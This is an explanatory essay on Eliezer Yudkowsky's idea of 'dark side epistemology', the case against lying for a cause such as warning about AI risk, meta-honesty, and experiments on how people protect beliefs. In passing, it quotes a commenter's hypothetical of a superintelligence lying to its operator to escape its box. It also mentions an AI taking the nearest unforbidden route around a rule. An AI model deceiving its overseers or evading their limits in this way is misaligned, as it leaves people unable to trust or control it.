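# Yudkowsky's "Dark Side Epistemology" and Honesty in Communicating AI Risk

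## What did Yudkowsky argue about lies and the rules of reasoning?

Dark side epistemology is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for false rules of reasoning that arise to protect a lie or a self-deception. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and how people acquire it. Yudkowsky introduced the term, which borrows "dark side" from *Star Wars*, in an October 2008 blog post. He argued that facts are so closely linked that anyone who defends a lie about one of them ends up lying about others, then about the general laws that connect them, and finally about how people ought to reason.

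Yudkowsky writes about rationality, decision theory and the dangers of advanced AI. In 2008 he was posting almost every day on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement, and in February 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum that grew out of it. The people and institutions that gathered around the two sites make up the rationalist community. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EA supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety.

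In 2000, Yudkowsky also co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It was previously called the Singularity Institute, after the "Singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI has since put much of its effort into warning the public. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case in a bestselling book in September 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looked back on it a year later. In November 2026, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) reported in *rcc's Shortform* a new MIRI advertising campaign due to run in cinemas and on the streets of New York.

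The audience in 2008 was far smaller, but people who thought the world was at stake already had an obvious reason to distort the truth. Yudkowsky's posts on lying are largely a reply to well-wishers who kept urging him to do so.

### Evidence as entanglement

The argument starts from an account of evidence that Yudkowsky gave a year earlier in *What is Evidence?* (2007), using the example of an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace and enters the walker's eye, the retina sends impulses to the brain, and the walker comes to believe that the lace is untied. The belief is informative because a tied lace would have sent different light into the eye and produced a different belief. Yudkowsky calls this connection entanglement, and warns that it is unrelated to quantum entanglement. An event is evidence about something only if the event happens differently depending on how that thing is.

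Compare a machine that beeps when you type in the winning lottery numbers, and also beeps when you type in losing ones. You learn nothing from the beep. Probability theory gives the reason in one line, where H is a claim, E is an event, and P(E | H) is the probability of the event if the claim is true:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

For the useless machine, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A beep from a machine that beeped for every winner and only one loser in a hundred would multiply the odds by 100. Yudkowsky himself states the condition in terms of Shannon mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

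Entanglement can pass from one thing to another. Light from the shoelace barely changes a rock, but it alters photographic film, so the photograph can serve as evidence about the lace. Beliefs and speech can pass entanglement on in the same way. If you tell a friend over the phone that your laces are untied, he has evidence about laces he cannot see, provided you would have said something else had they been tied. A liar breaks this chain, because if you would report tied laces either way, your report gives your friend no evidence, like the machine that always beeps.

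Yudkowsky finds the same fault in unconditional faith. He compares someone who would hold a belief no matter what they saw to a person who is blind because their retina stays in the same state no matter what light enters it.

### The pebble and the business trip

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (15 October 2008), Yudkowsky argues that if facts are connected to other facts, a false statement will conflict with some of them, and the liar usually does not know which. He imagines showing a geologist a pebble and claiming that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or that the sea has not worn it enough. Yudkowsky is not a geologist and cannot guess what the giveaway would be. A detail that looks arbitrary to the liar, such as the name of a beach, may have a dozen connections that an expert can see.

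Yudkowsky reused the example two days later in *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), this time with a pebble from a driveway, and a geologist among his readers corrected him. Most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, though he could tell either from a mountain pebble. Yudkowsky put the correction in a footnote and added "Case in point". That was fair, because he had not known how the facts were connected. But the correction also counts slightly against him, since the lie he had chosen as an example of a risky one would have worked.

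His other example requires no expertise. A man falsely says that he was away on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says he can't discuss it because it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. His questioner is pleased that the firm now trusts him with such things and offers to call his boss to thank him, so the man has to say that the boss is out of the office. He planned one lie and has told three, and the third will work only until the boss returns, presumably the next day.

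Yudkowsky grants that everything may physically influence everything else, but says people could notice far fewer of these connections. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon so weakly that no astronomer could work out from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. He also acknowledges that many lies never come to light and many liars never suffer for them. He concludes only that someone who tells the truth or keeps quiet runs fewer risks he cannot see than someone who lies. He adds that even by his own ethics it is sometimes fine to say nothing, which he had to spell out in his later codes of honesty.

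A reader objected that people seldom check what they hear, so even blatant lies work. Yudkowsky replied that honesty is an end in itself, and that people underrate its practical benefits because those benefits come from rare surprises. This claim is easier to defend than the stronger one the post's title suggests.

### From facts to laws to the rules of reasoning

The man with the business trip could still confess, but *Dark Side Epistemology*, published on 17 October, is about people who cannot or will not confess and who face a questioner with good arguments.

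Yudkowsky's main example is the creationist, who believes that a designer, not natural selection, shaped living things. To argue this plausibly to a biologist, the creationist would have to lie about nearly every part of the organism, from the layout of the human retina to the weak forces that hold proteins in shape. Lying about evolution itself, the general theory that links these facts, is less work, and Yudkowsky thinks most creationists do that instead. But scientists' reasons for accepting the theory rest on shared standards of what counts as support, so the creationist goes on to misstate those standards. He says that evolution is "only a theory", as if scientists used the word to mean a guess, or he treats a scientist's admission that she is not absolutely certain as an admission that she does not know.

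The steps matter because each lie applies to more subjects than the last. A lie about the retina concerns only that subject, but a lie about what a theory is also affects physics and medicine if anyone takes it seriously.

Yudkowsky then describes the same process within one person. A man believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for his evidence, he is puzzled that he should need any. The other person replies that beliefs in general require evidence. The man treats this rule as an enemy to beat back, so he claims that beliefs about dragons are an exception. His critic then explains why the rule exists. To draw a correct map of a city, you have to walk the streets and record what you see. If you sit in your living room and draw lines at random, the map will almost certainly be wrong, whether it is a map of streets or of dragons. The man treats this explanation as an enemy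 too. He says that "almost certainly" leaves a chance, and that he need not give up his belief until someone makes the case certain.

In another version, the man has already said in public that beliefs require evidence, without realising that this applied to his dragon. He quickly says that the dragon belongs to "a separate magisterium". The phrase echoes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that science and religion each have authority over their own domain. The man can then keep requiring evidence for other beliefs without having to provide any for the dragon.

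Yudkowsky fears the "Lie That Must Be Protected", a false belief whose holder thinks he has to defend it from evidence and argument. The holder need not even fully believe it, so long as he believes that he ought to. False beliefs are not disastrous in themselves, since someone who wrongly believes there is a dragon in his garage can look and correct the mistake. But someone protecting a lie comes to reject the methods that could expose it, and he needs those methods for everything else he thinks about. In Yudkowsky's telling, he first denies that beliefs need evidence, then that maps should match the territory, and then that truth is a good thing. Yudkowsky writes that giving another person such a belief to protect is comparable to giving them a lobotomy.

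The argument is logically convincing. If a rule of reasoning undermines your belief and you insist on keeping the belief, you have to reject the rule or at least make an exception to it. Yudkowsky also claims that people actually go from one step to the next, but he supports this with only one sketch of creationism and one invented conversation. It is also unclear how far the damage spreads in someone who is content to make exceptions.

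Yudkowsky also argues that once somebody has invented a bad rule to defend a lie, the rule can spread without the lie. His example is the saying that everyone has a right to their own opinion. He asks whether anyone would need such a saying to protect a truth, or only to protect something from the truth. People who never told the original lie accept the saying as wisdom and repeat it in good faith, and Yudkowsky thinks most of them are "more duped than duplicitous". He gives no history of the saying, and it could easily have another origin, since it also expresses the reasonable view that nobody should punish people for what they think.

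Yudkowsky saw that people could misuse this idea to dismiss arguments without answering them. Near the end of the essay, he forbids readers to reject an inconvenient principle by saying that someone on the dark side made it up. They must refute the proposition itself, whatever its inventor intended. This rule follows from his account of evidence. A person with bad motives can state a sound rule, so the motive alone is weak evidence of whether the rule is sound.

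The comments under the post show that some readers needed the warning. Yudkowsky had asked for examples of dark side epistemology, meaning bad general rules, not just false beliefs. One reader gave a good example, the idea that it is a sin even to question one's faith. Another sent a long list that included animal rights, the laziness of the poor and the need for wind and solar power. A third pointed out that these were specific claims with no bearing on how to reason. Someone then defended part of the list by saying that people who favour animal rights are probably moved by cuteness or by worry about eating sick animals. That commenter was dismissing a view by guessing at its supporters' motives, which the post had told readers not to do.

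### A rule for people with a cause

So far the advice against lying is practical, because it rests on the hidden harm that lies do. In the same weeks, Yudkowsky also wrote several posts against the reasoning of someone who accepts that harm but still thinks a particular lie is worth it for a great cause.

Yudkowsky had prepared for this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, published on 14 October 2008. Suppose that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they want power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. Such people will feel righteous when they reach for power whether or not the tribe will benefit, so by the definition of evidence above, the feeling is not much evidence that it will. He calls this running on corrupted hardware, and he proposes a rule that sounds like a paradox: anyone who cares about the tribe should refuse to cheat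 his way into power, even when the tribe would gain by it. He still judges acts by their results. The rule is for creatures who know that their estimates of those results are biased in their own favour.

On 19 October he applied the thought to his own work. Every so often, he wrote, someone suggested that he lie for the cause. He could say that the Singularity was definitely coming soon, to get attention, or hide his uncertainty, because rivals sounded certain. Occasionally someone even suggested telling Christians that the AI would create Christian Heaven, or telling the US government that it would secure American dominance forever. Yudkowsky said he flinched even to write down those last two, and he did not admit to wanting to follow any of this advice. The weakness he admitted to was having been badly wrong. He had once believed that a superintelligence would automatically do what was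 right, or else that there was no right thing to do, and he had rushed towards writing code. He later decided that much more basic research had to come first.

Yudkowsky had told people what he thought, including that he didn't know whether the Singularity was five years off or fifty, so he could explain his change of mind by listing the reasons for it. If he had promised ten years and certain success, he could not have truthfully explained how he got from the old story to the new one. He says that even one-sided optimism would have left his supporters stuck in their old view. He describes his ethics as having worked as "safety rails on cliffs I didn't see".

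This is Yudkowsky's own testimony about his virtue, and nobody can compare it with a career in which he lied. He grants that he might be imagining the effect. He also concedes that a practised liar can learn to explain away sudden changes of policy, and cites the Soviet Union and its Western admirers. He answers that people get good at whichever they practise, honesty or deception, and that his advisers were plainly not experts at deception, since most of them had proposed their lies on public mailing lists that Google indexed.

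Yudkowsky stated the general rule a day later, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). An ethical injunction is a rule not to do something even when you have concluded that it is right. He gives two grounds for such rules. One is corrupted hardware, and the other is what he calls a black-swan bet, a gamble that usually brings a small gain but occasionally a loss far larger than all the gains, for reasons the gambler never considered. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he gave rough numbers for such a case. In his example, a person who overrules an old prohibition is right nine times in ten, but the tenth time does a hundred times as much damage as a success does good. If each success counts as a gain of 1, the average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100, or a loss of 9.1 per attempt. Someone who had seen only a few successes would think they were doing well.

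Hanson worried that any society will try to add its own favourite rules, such as never questioning the leader, to the set that nobody may think himself clever enough to break. Yudkowsky answered that a rule deserves such caution only if there is a record of people overriding it with bad results. That is a sensible test, though he admits that the record is unclear because the winners write the history and forgive their own crimes.

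Yudkowsky's strictest proposed injunction is against deceiving yourself. He can think of a hard case involving killing. In the Second World War, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid told a ferry watchman that he and his men were escaping the Gestapo. The watchman left them alone, and Haukelid sank the ferry to destroy Germany's supply of heavy water. Eighteen people died, and Yudkowsky cannot say a word against it. He knows of no comparable case for self-deception. Some people have surely been better off with a false belief, just as some lottery ticket always wins, but nobody can tell in advance which false belief will help, and people who have hidden the facts from themselves cannot estimate what they stand to lose.

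A clever person might propose adding corrupted hardware and black swans to the calculation, then lying if the answer still came out in favour. Yudkowsky replies that the second calculation runs on the same brain as the first. He has also noticed that people who claim to have outgrown their ethics always revise them towards leniency, although the modern world is more complicated than the one the old rules came from, and one might expect some revisions to make them stricter. He turns the argument about pebbles and dragons into advice to a movement when he says that those who urge him to lie about the Singularity never mention that he would have to protect the lie from every truth that threatens it, and from every technique for finding truths.

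On 21 October he also argued that if you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, and other people can guess that about you, then your word becomes worthless when the fate of the world is at stake. He wrote that ethics he would abandon even then would be no ethics at all. This is in tension with his statement the day before that he doubted whether he could endorse any rule as binding in every possible situation. It is also in tension with his reply to a reader who asked about people hiding Jews from the SS, which he agreed was a case for lying and accepting the risks. The cases differ, though, because someone hiding Jews doesn't need the officer's trust after he leaves, while a campaigner needs the public to keep believing him, especially about the danger he would be most tempted to exaggerate.

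## Does defending a lie really lead to bad rules of reasoning?

Yudkowsky's argument contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others: liars tend to get caught, one lie needs more lies to support it, and protecting a lie corrupts the rules by which people reason. Only the third is dark side epistemology. Few people have watched someone's standards of evidence decline, but most can remember a lie that unravelled, so the first two claims make the third easier to believe.

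### Do liars get caught?

Yudkowsky gives no numbers for the risks that liars overlook, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a lie conflicts with 12 facts that somebody could check, and each has an independent 5% chance of being checked. The chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A liar who thought only about the fact he lied about would have guessed 5%. But if each fact has a 0.5% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is only about 6%.

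Connected facts expose a lie only if someone checks them, which is why the 2008 objection that listeners rarely check is so strong. Some lies are also connected to almost nothing that anyone could check. One commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* gave the example of lying about why you did something, especially if your motives were vague and the lie sounds more likely than the truth.

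The longer a lie has to last, the more likely it is to be checked. If the 0.5% is a monthly chance, the chance of at least one check over 20 years is 1 − 0.995^240, or about 70%. Somebody who lies in public for a cause also has opponents who look for false claims. The first claim is therefore plausible for long-lived lies told by prominent people, but not for most everyday lies.

Telling the truth also has risks. Another commenter pointed out that when a boss has prepared a false story, the honest employee can end up looking like the liar. He wanted someone to sort situations into types and compare how often truths and lies lead to escalating problems in each, which would be a better test than exchanging examples.

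### One lie or many?

A third commenter described two lies his family had told. His grandmother hid Jews during the Nazi occupation, and when a Gestapo officer asked, she told him there was nobody there. During the Rwandan genocide, the family hid a Hutu man in their home in France for a few weeks. The man's relatives had died for helping Tutsi, but the French authorities thought only Tutsi were in danger and could have expelled him. The commenter, then a teenager, had to keep making excuses for not inviting his friends home.

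The grandmother needed one lie because the officer asked one question, whereas friends who expect to visit will keep asking. How many lies you need seems to depend mostly on how many people ask, how often, and whether you can get away with not answering. Neither lie visibly harmed the family's reasoning, since they all knew exactly who was in the house. The second claim can therefore be true even when the third is false.

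The best-known experiment on how lies grow tested a fourth claim, that lying gets easier with practice. In 2016 the neuroscientists Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot and two colleagues showed 55 people pictures of jars of pennies. Each participant advised an unseen partner on how much money a jar held. In some blocks of 60 rounds, the participant secretly gained if the partner guessed too high, and over those rounds the exaggerations got larger. The participants never had to defend an earlier answer, so the experiment didn't quite test the second claim. According to The Guardian's *From porkies to whoppers* (2016), the researchers suspected that the brain's response to lying was changing, and not simply that one lie was making another necessary.

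Their brain scans fitted this idea. In 25 participants, activity in a region linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, fell as the lying went on, and a larger fall predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American for *Liar, Liar* that the work needed repeating with a larger sample. Whether dishonesty grows may also depend on how experimenters pay people. Garrett's team paid for one round chosen at random. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, the researchers paid for every correct round, and dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline over time.

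In a follow-up with 25 people, Garrett's team found that lies grew when only the liar gained, but found no clear growth when only the partner gained. In the main experiment, lies that benefited both also grew, and they were the largest, averaging about £13, compared with £7 for lies at the partner's expense. People who exaggerate a danger for humanity's sake often gain attention or donations too, so their position is closest to the condition in which people lied most.

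### Why it pays to attack the rule

The third claim is primarily about incentives and secondarily about psychology, and the odds rule from the previous section shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false claim starts at even odds and that three findings are each ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Multiplying gives odds of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1000 to 1, against the claim.

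The claim's defender can dispute the findings one at a time, but then he needs a separate story for each of the three, and another when the next finding arrives. He can instead deny the general law that makes the findings evidence. If he is right, each finding is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so every factor becomes 1 and the odds stay even. He can also deny that evidence matters for claims of this kind, and then he doesn't need to know what the findings are. Both of these broader denials also cover findings that nobody has made yet.

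He doesn't even have to deny the law outright. Suppose he says there is a 10% chance that it fails, in which case all the findings are worthless together. Compare that with a 10% chance that each finding is worthless for its own separate reason:

| Number of findings | Odds against the claim, with separate doubts | Odds against the claim, with one shared doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 5 to 1 | about 5 to 1 |
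| 3 | about 146 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |
| 6 | about 21,000 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

With separate doubts, each finding still multiplies the odds by 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 5.3. With the shared doubt, the odds after n findings are 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^n), which never exceeds 10, however large n is. This is why a creationist can protect their belief better by dismissing all the evidence for evolution as "only a theory" than by disputing a single finding about the retina.

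The easy defence puts other beliefs that the defender wants to keep at risk, because the same law supports them. If he is consistent, he loses them too. He can keep them by making an exception for his favourite claim, but then he has a rule whose only support is that he needs it.

Shared doubt can also be honest. A chemist who suspects that her scales are faulty should discount all their readings at once, using the same calculation. The dark-side defender goes wrong by choosing the size of the doubt to save the claim. The arithmetic shows that he has a reason to do this, but not that people actually do it.

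### What people do when evidence threatens a belief

Psychologists have observed this kind of reasoning. *Falling on deaf ears* (Munro, 2011) describes an experiment Munro had published the year before. He recruited people who believed the stereotype that homosexuality is linked to mental illness, and others who disbelieved it. Each person read short research summaries that either all supported the stereotype or all contradicted it. The summaries left out the methods, so readers couldn't easily blame a badly run study. Those whose belief was contradicted were more likely to say that science could not answer the question, a response Munro calls the "scientific impotence excuse".

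More importantly here, the same people also became more doubtful that science could settle unrelated questions, including the effects of spanking, the health effects of herbal supplements and the link between star signs and personality. This is what Yudkowsky predicts when a bad rule spreads beyond the belief it was meant to protect. But Munro measured these doubts soon after the threat, and they may have faded once people no longer needed them.

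The first result held up in a German experiment whose researchers registered their predictions in advance. In it, 901 people read invented studies comparing acupuncture with massage for back pain. Believers in acupuncture agreed more strongly that science cannot settle the question after reading evidence against acupuncture (an average of 3.08 on a six-point scale) than after reading evidence for it (2.68). The effect was small to medium (0.39 standard deviations), and even believers who read the evidence against acupuncture leaned slightly towards trusting science on average.

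Mixed evidence made much more difference. People with no opinion about acupuncture averaged 3.76 when the studies disagreed and about 2.9 when they agreed. Because these people had no belief to protect, much of what looks like an excuse may be an ordinary reaction to confusing evidence. The experiment also left open whether the doubt spreads to other subjects, and Yudkowsky's argument depends most on that spread.

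A closely related defence is to say that the question was never about facts. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports four experiments on beliefs that no evidence can refute. In *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, a Scientific American article, two of the researchers describe showing 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific facts for or against their position. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion, rather than fact, when the facts went against them than when the facts supported them.

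In another experiment, some of the 117 religious participants read about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, as a challenge to religion. Fradera (2015) explained in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications* that those participants then gave more weight to reasons such as the impossibility of a moral life without God, and relatively less to archaeological evidence. The effect appeared only among the most religious.

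The other two experiments tested what people gain from this. Among 103 religious participants, the most devout reported stronger beliefs after reading that nobody could ever test God's existence than after reading that science might one day investigate it. Among 179 Americans, the researchers gave about half a one-sentence reminder that much of President Obama's record was open to factual testing. Encouragingly, the reminder shrank the gap between his supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40%.

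The samples are small, but these experiments test the third claim more directly than anything else here, and they support its first step, that people change their view of what counts as evidence when the evidence goes against them. None of the experiments followed anyone from one excuse to a worse one, and Yudkowsky's story about a man who ends up denying that truth is good depends on that progression. It is also unclear whether people adopt bad rules of reasoning when they have easier ways to protect a belief. One commenter under *Dark Side Epistemology* thought a large structure of false rules would endanger the belief by creating more places where it could conflict with reality, and that it is safer to call an unwelcome idea unpatriotic or elitist and never ask whether it is true.

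### The liar who knows the truth

Everyone in those experiments was defending something they believed. A deliberate liar is in a different position, as a reader named Roland pointed out in 2008. He agreed with Yudkowsky about people who deceive themselves, but said that some people who deceive others are very smart and know exactly which biases they are exploiting, and he gave marketing books as an example. If deceiving others always damaged the deceiver's reasoning, he added, a superintelligence that lied to its human operator to escape from its box would become stupid.

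Yudkowsky's reply was one line: "Roland, these are the Sith masters." In *Star Wars*, the Sith masters are villains who use the dark side knowingly, and the post had already distinguished them from "unwitting apprentices". The joke is also a large concession, because a master has to oppose the truth in public but can keep an accurate picture of the world for himself. He needs that picture, since a liar who forgets what is true can't tell which questions are dangerous.

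Newer experiments suggest that you don't have to be a master. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, flashed patterns of dots at students and asked which side had more. They paid ten times as much for one answer as for the other, whether or not it was correct. In the first experiment, 19 of 36 students ended up giving the higher-paying answer every time. In the second, 15 of 78 did.

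The constant cheaters had gradually come to lie all the time, but they still knew roughly what was true. After the task, the researchers asked the second group how often the profitable side had really had more dots. The right answer was 60 rounds in 100, so if the constant cheaters had come to believe their own answers, they should have guessed higher. They guessed 55 on average, against 61 for everyone else, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, constant cheaters rated their own answers as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs.

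The students had no reason to care about dots, though, and nobody challenged them. Someone whose career or faith depends on a lie may find it harder to keep track of what is true. These results are also not independent of the penny-jar study, since Dan Ariely worked on both.

Munro explained his results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. According to this well-known theory, people who say things they don't believe, without much outside pressure, should drift towards believing them. But the largest attempt to repeat the standard test of this prediction, called "induced compliance", failed across many laboratories, as Sleegers (2024) discussed in *When replication fails*. That failure somewhat weakens the case for expecting liars to come to believe their own lies, though it doesn't invalidate what Munro observed.

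The third claim is mainly about self-deceivers and people who adopt a liar's rules. A liar who invents a bad standard of evidence can ignore it in private, but his followers hear it from someone they trust and apply it to everything. This matters for movements because people who join later may hear only what the movement says in public.

### Can a research community avoid a topic safely?

Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, has extended this worry from lies to taboos. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, questioned whether a LessWrong debate about gender and offensive speech ten years earlier had helped AI safety. He thought it had probably done harm by associating the field with political drama. Davis replied in *Free Speech and Triskaidekaphobic Calculators* (2019) that people had noticed the danger from AI only because they followed an argument that sounded like science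 fiction to respectable academics. He argued that they would never have noticed it if they had started by protecting the reputation of whatever they were already working on.

The title refers to a calculator that does correct arithmetic but never displays the number 13. The simplest way to make one is to build an ordinary calculator and add an instruction to show something else whenever the answer is 13. People who don't yet understand arithmetic can't do that. If they are also under pressure never to produce a 13, they will probably build a machine that gets other sums wrong too. Davis thinks a community still working out how to reason about AI is in the same position.

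The calculator with the extra instruction is like Roland's skilled liar, since it works out the true answer without showing it. A single person can keep the true answer private, but a community that does much of its thinking in public discussion can't, which makes Davis's argument stronger than it first looks.

Hubinger could still reasonably reply that giving no answer is different from giving a wrong one. Researchers who stay out of a debate about gender need not believe or defend anything false, and Yudkowsky's own ethics allow silence. The harm from avoiding a topic depends on how closely it is connected to the work. Avoiding gender politics probably does little harm to a mathematician's research on AI, but a taboo on saying how likely the field is to fail would do a great deal of harm.

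Davis later made the same charge against Yudkowsky. His memoir *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023) describes a dispute that began in 2018, when Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that it is not lying to use words openly and explicitly in a way other people dislike. The tweet was part of an argument about transgender people and pronouns. Davis thought it contradicted Yudkowsky's earlier teaching that definitions can be wrong, because a useful word groups things that are really alike. In his view, Yudkowsky had bent a general rule about language to avoid trouble on one political question, which is what *Dark Side Epistemology* warns against.

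Yudkowsky had already clarified in 2020 that he did not think people could define words however they liked, and Davis welcomed this as an answer on the philosophical point. The complaint about motive is harder to settle, because someone who says that a disputed definition isn't a lie would use the same words whether he believed it or was afraid of a fight.

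## What counts as lying, and is it dishonest to keep quiet?

Davis's complaint could be fair even if Yudkowsky believed every sentence he wrote, because Davis objects to the bending of a principle, not to a false statement. Yudkowsky's own rule of honesty would not forbid that. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he describes the code he had long followed, which was never to say something he believed to be literally false where people would go on thinking he believed it. The code allows jokes, quotations and silence. He illustrates it with the wizards in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may keep the truth to themselves but never say a thing that isn't so.

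### The literal-truth code

Yudkowsky claims three benefits for the code. People who have watched you keep it can believe you more easily, because they would have to suppose that you broke a rule you care about, not just that you told an ordinary fib. Asking whether each sentence is true also trains you to notice the half-truths you tell yourself. Finally, he thinks keeping the code is good for the soul, or at least for his own.

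Yudkowsky had still never recommended the code to anyone. To follow it, you need a quick, truthful answer to "How are you?" on a bad day. He can say "Getting along", but a slower talker is left with "Horribly" or an awkward pause. His income also didn't depend on people who would mind his following the code. For someone less secure, the code could even get in the way of clear thinking, since a person who can't lie about their beliefs has a reason not to form any that would get them into trouble. Somebody once suggested for this reason that rationalists should practise lying, which Yudkowsky thought was a terrible solution to a real problem.

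The code also fails when you are hiding someone. Suppose you sheltered a fugitive last night and a friend asks what you were doing. You could say that you can neither confirm nor deny anything, which Yudkowsky calls Glomarizing, after a CIA ship. But if you say that only when you have something to hide, it gives you away. To avoid this, you would have to say it on ordinary days too. Since there are so many things you might have been hiding, you could never answer any question. If the police are asking, they won't know about your policy or be impressed by it. Glomarizing works better for a narrow subject where people expect it, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons.

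### Being honest about when you would lie

Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so he wanted a firmer basis for honesty than a rule against lying that he knew he would break. His proposal, meta-honesty, starts with "Be at least as honest as an unusually honest person." If asked, especially under this code, its followers must also try to give a frank and accurate picture of when they would lie. They must never swear by their meta-honesty that they would tell the truth in a hypothetical case where they would lie. In return, nobody may use such questions to uncover particular facts, and if someone tries, followers should refuse to answer whether or not they have a secret.

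A listener who knows your exceptions to honesty can work out how far to trust your answers. Say Yudkowsky tells a friend that he stayed at home last night. The friend knows that he wouldn't lie about going to the cinema, and that if he had been on a secret date he would have said he couldn't discuss it. She also knows that he would lie to protect a fugitive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she had thought it 90% likely that he was at home, 9% that he was at the cinema and 1% that he was hiding someone. His answer rules out the cinema, so the probability that he was at home rises to about 98.9%, and the probability that he was hiding someone rises to about 1.1%. Even if he is lying, his answer gives her no evidence that he wasn't hiding a fugitive.

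That works only for a listener who has every possibility in mind, and Yudkowsky concedes that real listeners don't. He says it is still deception, and you should be ready to defend the lie to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty. He warns in capital letters that, under the code, being honest about when you would lie does not make lying okay. You also have to be willing to publicly defend each exception as a case where even an unusually honest person should lie.

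One of Yudkowsky's own exceptions concerns whether he would hide having robbed a bank during a temporary schizophrenic breakdown. He says he would first try technical truths or refuse to answer, but might in the end conceal it so as not to have his work "trashed for no reason". He would still tell people who needed to know whether they could rely on him. Readers learn something real about him from this, as his honesty code intends, but a person with a cause will be tempted to widen an exception for important work.

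People may not reward this sort of candour, either, which would put a meta-honest politician at a disadvantage. The psychologist Emma Levine described an experiment on this in the Hidden Brain podcast episode *When It's Okay to Lie*. Each participant judged one of two people who told the same lie. One had said that lying is always wrong, and the other that it is sometimes wrong. On average, participants trusted the hypocrite more, apparently because they feared that someone who admits exceptions will make too many.

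### Silence or a kind lie?

Both of Yudkowsky's codes treat silence as better than a false statement. He came to doubt this partly because of a study led by Levine, with seven experiments and 3,883 participants, on lies meant to help the listener. According to the abstract quoted in *Meta-Honesty*, speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a kind lie, and listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers paid more attention to the downsides of lying for themselves, such as guilt, while listeners cared whether the lie would help or hurt them. The economist Robin Hanson drew the lesson "Mention all relevant issues, even if you have to lie about them", which Yudkowsky could not bring himself to accept.

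Levine told Hidden Brain that doctors and patients split the same way when a prognosis is bad but uncertain. Doctors would rather say nothing than offer false hope, while patients would rather have false hope than hear nothing. She had a similar experience when an ultrasound technician stared at one spot on the screen and then told her only that the doctor would talk to her.

But both doctors and patients ranked the truth first, so these results don't support lying to the public. They do undermine the idea that silence is the considerate choice, and staying silent may mostly ease the speaker's conscience.

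Whether silence can be a lie depends partly on what we mean by "lie". Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, told people about Bob and Mary, who own a paint shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when the lime-green paint is running low. Bob doesn't want to buy more, so when it runs low he says nothing. When the researchers asked only whether Bob had lied, 58% said yes. When other participants could tick any of several descriptions, 96% ticked that he had withheld information, a quarter that he had misled Mary, and only 6% that he had lied. It looks as if many in the first group said yes because it was the only way to express disapproval.

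If Bob had explicitly agreed to tell Mary about the paint, 85% said he had lied, compared with 41% if he had refused. This was the blunt yes-or-no question again, so the 85% is probably too high, and some people may have thought the lie was his insincere promise. But the gap is still large, and it matters for anyone whose job is to inform people.

Whether misleading someone is morally as bad as lying is a separate question, and people are divided on it. In a survey in *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% thought it worse to give patients false information than to mislead them with a selected truth, 16% thought the selected truth was worse, and 42.5% saw no moral difference.

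### True sentences that mislead

Davis thinks the literal-truth code is too weak. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), he points out that "literally true" can mean either "true as my audience will understand it", which is hard to establish, or "true on some reading", which is easy to satisfy. He isn't sure he can remember when he last told an unambiguous lie, though he allows that he may be unusually honest or just forgetful.

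His example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy that is better than steel. The institute says in a report that a sudden fissure may possibly appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely discount some unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines a young scientist drafting this report and checking that each sentence is literally true. Every sentence is true, but the public concludes that the metal is dangerous.

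Davis fears that the code might train people to mislead. He borrows the idea from AI safety that an AI forbidden one bad way to reach its goal will take the nearest way nobody forbade. Likewise, a person with strong reasons to deceive and a rule against false sentences may get very good at misleading people with true ones, and feel honest all the while. Warwick Business School's *Omission impossible* describes many staff as preferring selective truths or silence to a direct lie. That fits Davis's worry but doesn't show that following a code makes anyone worse. Davis also grants that the code has some value between enemies, who can do each other less harm with selected truths than with falsehoods.

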